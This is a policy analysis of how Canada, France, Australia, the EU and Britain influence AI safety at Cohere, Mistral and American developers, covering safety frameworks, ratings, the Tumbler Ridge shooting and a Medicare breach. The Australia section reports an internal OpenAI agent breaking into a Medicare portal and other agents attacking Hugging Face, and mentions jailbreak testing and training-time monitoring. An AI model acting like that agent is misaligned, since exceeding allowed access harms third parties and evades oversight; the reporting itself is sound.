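C-34 would probably affect Cohere much less. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by the blogger arcanistzed, says the bill covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and are on publicly accessible websites or applications. An office assistant that Cohere installs inside a bank's own systems does not seem to fit that description. The commission could stop a public chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but as ministers have described the two bills, neither would make a developer test whether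 its model can find security holes in software.

Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 "an important first step" but said its value would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). In August the bill was at second reading, an early stage, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*. In September Solomon promised that the new regulator would have "teeth", Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*.

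Solomon has been more ambitious about international oversight. On 3 December 2026 he said the world urgently needed an AI safety board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). It would be based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. A similar AI board could warn governments about a dangerous model, but it could not make Cohere withhold one unless governments gave it that power.

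### What the order of events shows

| Date | Regulation | Support for Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The government introduces C-27, including AIDA | |
| September 2023 | Cohere signs the voluntary code | |
| November 2023 | Champagne proposes duties for general-purpose systems | |
| March 2024 | Cohere asks the committee to narrow them | |
| December 2024 | | The government promises up to C$240 million |
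| January 2025 | C-27 dies | |
| March 2025 | | The government finalises the C$240 million |
| June 2025 | Solomon puts economic benefits ahead of regulation | Cohere and the government announce a partnership |
| August 2025 | | The two sign a memorandum of understanding |
| September 2025 | The Logic reports that AIDA will not return in full | |
| June 2026 | The government publishes its strategy and introduces C-34 and C-36 | |
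| October 2026 | | The government promises to buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares |

The October 2026 investment cannot explain why AIDA died 21 months earlier, and it came after the main decisions about what would replace the bill. It could still influence what the government does next, including how it writes the regulations under C-34. Officials may have expected to invest in Cohere before they announced it, so the dates do not rule out some influence on the June 2026 strategy.

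The C$240 million is a more plausible influence on the decisions of 2025 and 2026. By the time Solomon took office, his government had put that money into Cohere, and ministers regarded the company as a national success. But the government had promised the money while AIDA was still before Parliament, so supporting Cohere had not required it to abandon the bill.

American pressure may also have played a part. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. But avoiding Washington's anger was unlikely to be the government's main concern, because it began with C-34, a law aimed at products such as ChatGPT that could bring large fines for American chatbot companies.

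Industrial policy explains more of Canada's plans to regulate AI than its backing of Cohere does. The strategy aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and ministers feared that heavy regulation would slow adoption. Solomon mocked both the "cheerleaders" who oppose any regulation and those who want to stop AI altogether. He argued that people would use AI more if they trusted it. This helps to explain why he chose laws on children's safety and privacy, since users notice those problems more readily than a weakness in a model's safety testing.

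Other countries' policies support this explanation. Neither Britain nor Australia had a company like Cohere to protect, but Britain was relying on voluntary measures for general-purpose AI and Australia planned to regulate only high-risk uses, as Cohere pointed out in its 2024 submission.

Canada is still interested in AI safety. The November 2026 budget cited a C$150 million investment in LawZero, a Montreal organisation that works on safe AI, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The government seems more willing to fund safety research than to impose safety tests on developers, which suits Google and OpenAI as well as Cohere.

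### What would count as protection

C-34 would burden Cohere's American competitors more than Cohere, but sparing Cohere is not enough to prove favouritism. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot rules cover public chatbots because those are the products ministers were worried about. Solomon presented the rules as a response to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's behaviour months earlier without telling the police. The rules may not cover OpenAI's business software either.

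The case that Canada has protected Cohere from regulation currently rests on the company's access to officials, ministers' praise for it and the timing of the investments. A document showing that officials dropped a safety duty because it would hurt Cohere would be much stronger evidence. So would an exemption that, without a safety reason, covered Cohere's products but not similar ones from its competitors.

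The regulations under C-34 could provide a better test. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, they could exclude chatbots that serve only certain purposes, and the law would apply only to services with enough users. If the government excluded all workplace assistants because children do not use them, the exclusion would have a reasonable purpose and would help Microsoft as much as Cohere. An exclusion only for assistants that run on Canadian-owned models would be hard to explain except as protection for Cohere.

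## Are Mistral and Cohere more careful about safety than the American companies?

No. Mistral has published less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on most points that outsiders can compare, and it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Cohere is harder to place because it has a safety framework and has outsiders attack its software before major releases, but has chosen not to set limits for the most dangerous abilities. Neither company's safety measures clearly stem from a request by the government that backs it, apart from Cohere's loosely worded agreement to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

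The American companies do not set a high standard. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

| | Mistral | Cohere | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | None by June 2026 | Since February 2025, without limits for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (Google) |
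| Published tests of dangerous abilities | None for Mistral Large 3 | Outside the framework's focus | Yes, for GPT-5.5 | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Outside testing before release | Little or nothing published | Security tests of major releases | Government institutes and private testers | Britain's institute | Outside testers |
| Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | F | Not graded | C | C+ | C |

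### The promise made in Seoul

The companies that made safety promises in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Cohere published its framework on 11 February, the last day of the summit. Mistral was one of six signatories without a framework in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

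Mistral may have written a safety framework in private. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer whose model carries systemic risk has to give the European Commission a framework, but does not have to publish it in full. Mistral says it trained Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*). Each chip can in theory perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the cluster would take about three months to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Large 3 could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on how long the training ran.

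Signing the Code is, by itself, weak evidence that a company is careful about safety. Google and the other four companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, Kroet (2025) reported. The safety chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk, though other developers may choose to adopt it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing can therefore commit OpenAI to a long list of duties and Cohere to hardly any.

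### Cohere's framework

Version 1.0 of Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) focuses on what could go wrong when a business uses Cohere's models. It rates each harm by likelihood and severity. Discrimination in a tool that summarises job applications scores high on both. Malware scores high or very high on severity but low on likelihood, because employers usually control what their staff do with company software.

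Most frameworks set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and state what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Cohere describes this approach but rejects it because it considers research on these dangers immature. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the difference more mildly, noting that Cohere and Nvidia stress risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophic ones. Still, the Seoul signatories had promised to set limits for severe risks, so Cohere published a framework as promised but left out the most important part, those limits.

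Before Cohere releases a model, the model must show "no significant regressions" from those Cohere has already launched. This rule is weak because it only compares a model with its predecessor. Suppose Cohere's current model refuses 95 of 100 requests for malware, and the next one also refuses 95 but writes much more effective malware in the other five cases. The new model could pass because its refusal rate has not fallen, even though it is more dangerous. A fixed limit on how much a model may help an attacker would catch the problem.

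The chief executive delegates the final decision to release a model to the chief scientist. The framework gives no outside body or board committee a say. The American companies have related problems. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind because it is unclear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

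Cohere is more specific about security. Before each significant release, an independent firm tries to break into the software packages that contain its models. Cohere also restricts staff access to unreleased weights and pays outsiders who find flaws. These measures probably matter more to a bank that installs Cohere's software next to its customer records than a test of the model's nuclear expertise would.

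### What the companies report when they release a model

American developers publish long reports with their main models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7 and published their findings. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions and 15 simulated computer networks. Google tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro gave people more help with weapons than they could find on the web.

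The institute found no mention of Mistral Large 3 being tested for biological, chemical or hacking risks. Mistral's model card lists the model's size, hardware and intended uses. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the documentation for a later model, Medium 3.5, covers its capabilities, access and pricing. Mistral may run more tests than it publishes, but its customers cannot check whether it does.

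The model cards that Nvidia publishes for the Mistral models it distributes add little. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the training and testing data as undisclosed and includes advice that businesses do additional testing for their own uses. Its card for a 2026 model, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, contains the same advice. The advice is sensible, but a business building an office assistant is unlikely to check whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

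Stanford's research centre CRFM asked AI developers to report on their own openness for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral did not send a report. Among the American companies, Anthropic did not send one either, but OpenAI and Google did. The researchers did not assess Cohere, and the Mistral model they assessed, Medium 3, is now out of date.

### Outside testers and incidents

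OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes access to GPT-5.5, along with private testers. Britain's institute also tested Claude Opus 4.7 by having it attack a simulated company network. Google used outside testers for its model. But OpenAI and Google pay some of their testers, and OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff were using the model before outside testing finished. The institute's reviewers also found that almost no company let independent experts check its safety evaluations as a whole.

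Cohere's outside tests mostly cover security. The company says in its framework that outsiders, such as the American standards agency NIST, "may" take part in Cohere's attempts to provoke harmful answers. It also mentions submitting only models that are already public to AI safety institutes' exercises.

Incidents are the hardest item to compare. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models that it has stopped. Cohere's framework gives outsiders a way to report security flaws, but contains no promise to publish serious incidents or notify a government about them. Cohere often could not see an incident, because it has no access to a customer's data when the model runs on the customer's own machines. The same is true of Mistral's downloadable models. A low number of known incidents would therefore be poor evidence that either company's models were safe.

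### Independent ratings

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded companies in six areas, using public information and answers to a questionnaire. Each company's score is the average of its grades, with an A worth 4. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33, behind the Chinese company DeepSeek with 0.47.

Mistral's score should be treated with some caution because the company did not answer the questionnaire, and the experts could not easily tell a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. Some of the criteria, such as whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, also reflect the institute's own views. But changing the weights of the six areas would not help Mistral much, because no company received a lower letter grade in any of them. The grades rely on evidence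 from before 3 June 2026 and do not cover models released since then.

The most detailed assessment of Cohere's safety framework comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Cohere could have scored 51 per cent by adopting its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion.

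The study measured companies' written promises, and a company can break a detailed promise or do more than it promised. The criteria also favour companies that plan for catastrophes, which Cohere had deliberately not done. Cohere's score of 8 per cent is strong evidence that it has made few commitments that outsiders can hold it to, but weak evidence about the quality of its security.

Two older tests gave opposite impressions of Mistral. One was the *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. It found two of Mistral's image-reading models 60 times more likely than models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce material that sexually exploited children, and 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Multiples like these can look dramatic when the competitors' models almost never fail.

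By contrast, the industry consortium MLCommons rated a 2024 Mistral model "Very Good" on safety in French (MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*). MLCommons tested the model with a filter that checks its answers, and someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. Both tests are too old to describe Mistral's current models.

The American companies' advantage is also shrinking in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now consider whether competitors would pause too. Mistral never published such a promise in a framework.

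### Do weaker models need fewer safeguards?

Cohere defends its approach by saying it should deal with risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" in the businesses it serves. In early 2025 it objected that studies of AI and biological weapons looked only at access to information, one of many steps, and did not properly compare AI with the internet. Arthur Mensch of Mistral likewise thinks his competitors exaggerate extreme dangers.

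Cohere's objection was reasonable at the time, but it is somewhat weaker now. Google's comparison with the web addressed one of its complaints. The danger in computer security is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for as little as US$50 each. There is less evidence on biology. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that no company had run controlled trials to test whether the graded models helped people cause harm.

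How far the defence works depends on the risk.

| Risk | Does it grow with capability? | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown software flaws | Strongly | Attackers can work without anyone monitoring them |
| Expert help with biological weapons | Strongly | The developer cannot withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards |
| Abusive images or text, and simple scams | Little, because a mediocre model is good enough | Users can remove the safeguards |
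| Leaking files after reading an attacker's hidden instructions | Not reliably; a weaker model may be easier to fool | Customers can examine the model and isolate it from other systems |
| Discrimination in hiring | Little | Customers can test the model themselves |

For the first two risks, a less capable model needs less protection. Anthropic's higher grade does not mean that Mythos is less dangerous than Mistral Large 3, and a company with a stronger model should have to do more. But a developer has to test a model to know that it is weak. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below its threshold for help with weapons, and published the tests behind that conclusion. Mistral could have supported its own case the same way, and basic tests would cost little compared with training the model.

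The defence does not work for the other three risks, and Mistral does badly on some of them. The Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral and DeepSeek performed significantly worse than the other companies on standard safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Open weights weaken Cohere's argument in particular. Cohere rated malware as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, and it accepted in the same framework that its models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. Cohere now advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful model yet, as "available open-source". The risk assessment does not cover that release, because someone who downloads the model at home has no employer supervising them.

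Stronger Chinese models are freely available, which is a good reason not to panic about Mistral's and Cohere's current ones. That doesn't justify skipping testing, though, because either company could publish a model that is better than its competitors' at one dangerous task without being the best overall.

### Is sponsorship the reason?

Government backing explains little about which AI companies publish safety frameworks. Abu Dhabi backs both G42, which had published one by December 2025, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which had not. Canada backs Cohere, which had also published one by then, and France backs Mistral, which had not. Evidently, not all governments that support AI companies insist on a framework, and a single government may not insist on one from every company it backs.

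Size does not explain much either. Magic, a small American start-up, published a framework, so Mistral could have afforded to write one. xAI had far more money than Mistral and still received an F. Money matters more for testing, since a small company will struggle to hire virologists and security researchers for every release.

Business models and managers' beliefs fit the pattern better. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, Chinese companies known for open models, also scored below 1 in the index and had published no frameworks. The reviewers found Mistral more dismissive of extreme risks than any other company they graded. Managers who consider a danger unlikely have little reason to pay to test for it. Anthropic's founders started their company largely because they worried about such dangers.

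Law also influences the American companies. California now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute noted that several companies had expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before California passed its law.

Sponsorship could still have had a small effect, since Mistral might have been even less careful without French support. But Mistral published no safety framework, so French support cannot have improved its record on that point. Working for governments has not visibly made Mistral accept more responsibility either. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral promotes its defence products as a matter of European sovereignty while disclaiming responsibility for how its customers use them.

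The Seoul deadline explains the timing of Cohere's framework better than pressure from Ottawa does, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the same month. The funding dates might suggest pressure, since Cohere published the framework two months after Canada promised it C$240 million and a month before the government finalised the money. But Cohere (2025) presented the framework as part of its commitments to the industry and as a response to its customers' needs. It thanks an American and a British research organisation for their comments and does not mention the Canadian government. If Ottawa did ask for a framework, it accepted one without limits for catastrophic risks.

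France had an even better opportunity, because it was hosting the summit by which Mistral had promised to publish a framework, and President Emmanuel Macron was promoting the company at the time. France would have lost almost nothing by asking Mistral to keep its promise, and Mistral would not have had to delay a product to publish the framework. Either French officials did not ask, or Mistral refused.

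## How much influence do middle powers have over the American companies?

Middle powers have some influence over American AI companies, mostly over what they do after something has gone wrong. In 2026 Canada and Australia each persuaded OpenAI to change how it handles dangerous users or security breaches, and neither government relied on owning shares. No middle power is known to have stopped an American developer from releasing a model. The EU now has the legal power to order a model off its market, while Britain tests some models before release but cannot block their release.

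### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules on violence but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which it then required before contacting the police. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

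Lawyers dispute how seriously OpenAI's staff took the first account. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders refused (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Other lawsuits allege that the global affairs team overruled such a recommendation, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI does accept that its staff examined the account and that it did not alert the police.

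On 11 February, the day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives met a British Columbian official to discuss opening an office in Canada. The next day they asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. They did not initially tell the province that the company might have evidence, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).

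Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February, seeking stronger safeguards and a clearer procedure for reporting threats. The company brought no action plan, so the ministers gave it a chance to return with one before they considered legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed two days later. On 4 March Solomon pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more.

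| What OpenAI changed or promised | When | Did Ottawa cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for reporting users to the police | "Several months" before 26 February | No, the change came before the shooting |
| A direct contact with Canadian police | After the February meeting | Yes, O'Leary wrote that ministers had asked for it |
| A new look at accounts it had already flagged | After the March call | Probably, because Solomon asked for it |
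| A report on how it finds dangerous repeat offenders | Promised in March | Probably |
| Tighter limits on weapons information and violent chats | Announced in October | Unclear, because lawsuits and other criticism also pushed OpenAI to act |

The first change was the most important, and Ottawa cannot take credit for it. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked when the criteria had changed and got no answer, but a change made "several months" before the letter must have come before the attack, which happened only 16 days before the letter.

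The third change, a review of old cases, is valuable because OpenAI might have reported Van Rootselaar before the shooting if it had done one when it relaxed the criteria. Solomon asked Altman to re-examine every message the company had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's (2026) *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon announced that Altman had agreed, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* also noted that most of the pledges repeated O'Leary's letter. By September, Solomon's office said that OpenAI had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but that it was too early to call these steps sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

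OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the number does not show whether the changes worked. Even a large increase would not settle the question, because many of the users reported could be harmless.

Under the October measures, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even if a question looks innocent, and it will be able to end conversations with any user who seems fixated on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI also plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Neither article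 credits Canada with these measures.

### Where OpenAI resisted Canada

Canada had little to threaten OpenAI with beyond a future law. In April Solomon said he wanted to see the company's information before regulating, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. He had said earlier that month that the Canadian AI Safety Institute already had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, but the institute was still negotiating what information it would receive. By waiting, he gave OpenAI some control over how quickly the government could act. The institute's review was still going on in September.

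British Columbia's privacy commissioner had more formal power and met more resistance. In February, the office asked OpenAI for its policies and details of the attacker's conversations. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The RCMP, by contrast, said every company had complied with its requests in the criminal investigation.

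British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province wants money, the chat logs and changes to ChatGPT. In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection under the US Constitution as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

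The next provincial government could also drop the lawsuit. The government that filed it lost an election, and on 19 November the departing attorney general was still asking the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

OpenAI made easy concessions to ministers, giving them a police contact and a review of old cases, but it fought over the documents and conversations that could help prove it liable.

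### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's case began with a mistake in OpenAI's testing. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

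Documents released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline, show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
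| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent the email. The government added to the delay by taking another nine days to pass the warning to its own leaders. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the incident by then.

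Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and described several changes, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported:

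- OpenAI would tell affected organisations about a breach immediately, even if it did not yet fully understand what had happened.
- It now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in ways they should not.
- It was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.
- It would set up an Australian taskforce on the risks of more capable AI.

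There is already some evidence that the first two changes are real. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, and it is the easiest to measure of all the changes in the Canadian and Australian cases.

Australia probably deserves only part of the credit for OpenAI's changes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was reviewing old tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. That attack gave it a strong reason to improve its monitoring regardless of what Australia did. The promise to notify victims at once is more closely connected to Australia, because Kwon admitted under questioning that the company should have contacted ministers directly.

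Australian law gave the government little leverage over OpenAI. According to Head Topics, the agent had broken no current law, and the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government had some leverage over the industry because AI companies have been asking it to relax copyright law so they can train models on books and music. But it also wanted American companies to invest in Australia, which limited how much pressure it could apply.

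On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. Some press coverage made them sound more definite than they were. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but Reuters' headline was *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no start date.

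The government also plans a regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties, with legislation expected in 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would make expectations clear. He may be sincere, but a reporting duty would also burden OpenAI much less than a rule that could delay a release.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission does not need a scandal or an apology to make demands. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against American developers as well as Mistral. It can

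1. require a developer to provide documents and information;
2. examine the model itself, including through its source code, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk;
3. order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. fine a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or refuses access to the model.

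The Act caps fines at 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earned US$50 billion in a year, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026, could be fined up to US$1.5 billion. Anthropic's higher revenue in October would put its limit at about US$2.4 billion. The limits for fines in 2026 would be much lower, because they depend on 2025 turnover. Mistral's limit would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of its revenue is less than that.

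The power to restrict a model probably threatens OpenAI and Anthropic more than the fines do. They could pay a fine and carry on, but a withdrawal would cut them off from European customers and give competitors time to win those customers over.

In early December 2026 these powers were only four months old, and no fine or withdrawal order against an American developer was publicly known. The Commission can request documents without announcing it, so it may have done so privately. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

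A law can change behaviour before anyone enforces it, and several companies expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines approached. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had frameworks, so the law has probably added detail and deadlines to work they had already chosen to do.

The European Code of Practice might have led to faster reporting in a case like Medicare. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission within five days of learning about it, while OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia. However, the deadline might not cover a break-in by an unreleased model during a test.

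The Commission may hesitate to use its strongest power. European businesses rely on American models, so a withdrawal would hurt them too, and President Donald Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. No single government, including France's, can use the power on its own.

A single European country has used privacy law to restrict an American chatbot. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It restored the service after telling users more about how it used their data, giving them a way to object to its use in training, and adding an age check. Italy got these changes without having an AI champion or owning any part of OpenAI, but problems with privacy and children's access are easier to fix than a model's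 dangerous abilities.

### Britain's access before release

Britain has the least legal power of these four but sees new models earliest. Its AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the government signed memoranda with all three, none of them legally binding. A company that stopped cooperating would lose the institute's expertise and some goodwill, but would keep the right to sell its models.

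The testing has led the companies to fix weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI said some had led to fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different questions, and that the company had redesigned part of its protection as a result.

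A government's work led to these safety improvements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said the institute had made it delay or cancel a release. Both companies chose what to publish about the tests, so the institute may have had more effect than is known, or the companies may have left out advice they ignored.

Companies can also decide when Britain gets access to their models. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made at the Seoul AI summit over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Britain's AI Security Institute had reportedly received only after the public did. The reported delay came even though Britain has more legal reach over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over OpenAI or Anthropic.

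Companies may accept some British tests because the institute is useful to them, rather than because Britain has leverage. The institute employs specialists that companies would otherwise have to hire, and it can draw on the intelligence services' knowledge. Anthropic might well ask for its help even if ministers never mentioned testing. In that case, Britain makes models safer through this help, and would learn how much leverage it had only by asking for a delay that a company did not want.

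### The cases side by side

The table applies the four conditions for safety leverage to these cases and to the two governments with national champions. The credibility judgements are rough, because no government has fully carried out its threat.

| Government and company | What it could withhold | Is the threat credible? | Has it used its power for safety? | Do the models matter to the risk? | Known change in safety practice |
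|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Mistral | Contracts, introductions, a little capital | Weak, because France wants a domestic supplier | Not visibly | Yes for open weights and sensitive government work | None |
| Canada and Cohere | Instalments of up to C$1.6 billion | Moderate until the last payment | One vague promise | Mainly for customers' security | None |
| Canada and OpenAI | Light regulation and goodwill | Moderate after the shooting | Yes | Yes | Police contact and a review of old cases |
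| Australia and OpenAI | Light regulation, goodwill and help with copyright | Moderate after the breach | Yes | Yes | Faster warnings about breaches |
| EU and American developers | Permission to sell | Strong in law but untested | Yes, through binding duties | Yes | More detailed frameworks, partly because of the law |
| Britain and American developers | Expertise and goodwill | Weak | Yes | Yes | Repairs to safeguards |

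Relative to the companies' size, France and Canada have the most support to withhold from Mistral and Cohere, but they have mostly used this leverage to secure jobs, headquarters and domestic control. The other governments had less to offer OpenAI and asked it directly for safety measures.

### Has public scrutiny achieved more than ownership?

Canada offers the best comparison between a government's influence over an American company and over a national one, because the same minister, Evan Solomon, dealt with both OpenAI and Cohere. On the public record, he got more from OpenAI, which agreed to open a line to the police and to let the Canadian AI Safety Institute review its practices. Cohere was asking for up to C$1.6 billion, but the government announced only that the company would "keep working" with the same institute.

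The comparison puts ownership at some disadvantage, because OpenAI's concessions followed eight deaths in Canada and a break-in at a national institution in Australia, and no comparable incident has involved Cohere or Mistral. A minister can demand a great deal from a company after such an incident. If Cohere's AI office assistant leaked thousands of federal files, Canada might obtain just as much from Cohere, and the government's shares and the instalments it has not yet paid might help.

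Shareholders also tend to make requests in private, whereas Solomon announced his demands to the press, so ownership may have achieved more than is publicly known. But private requests would not explain why Mistral had still published no safety framework by June 2026.

It is easier to show that scrutiny worked than that market access did. Canada and Australia threatened to write laws, not to ban ChatGPT, and OpenAI faced embarrassing questions in both countries while it was trying to expand there. Italy's order is better evidence that market access worked, since OpenAI made its changes to restore the service. A much more important test will come if the European Commission ever demands changes to a model that its developer wants to keep selling in the EU.

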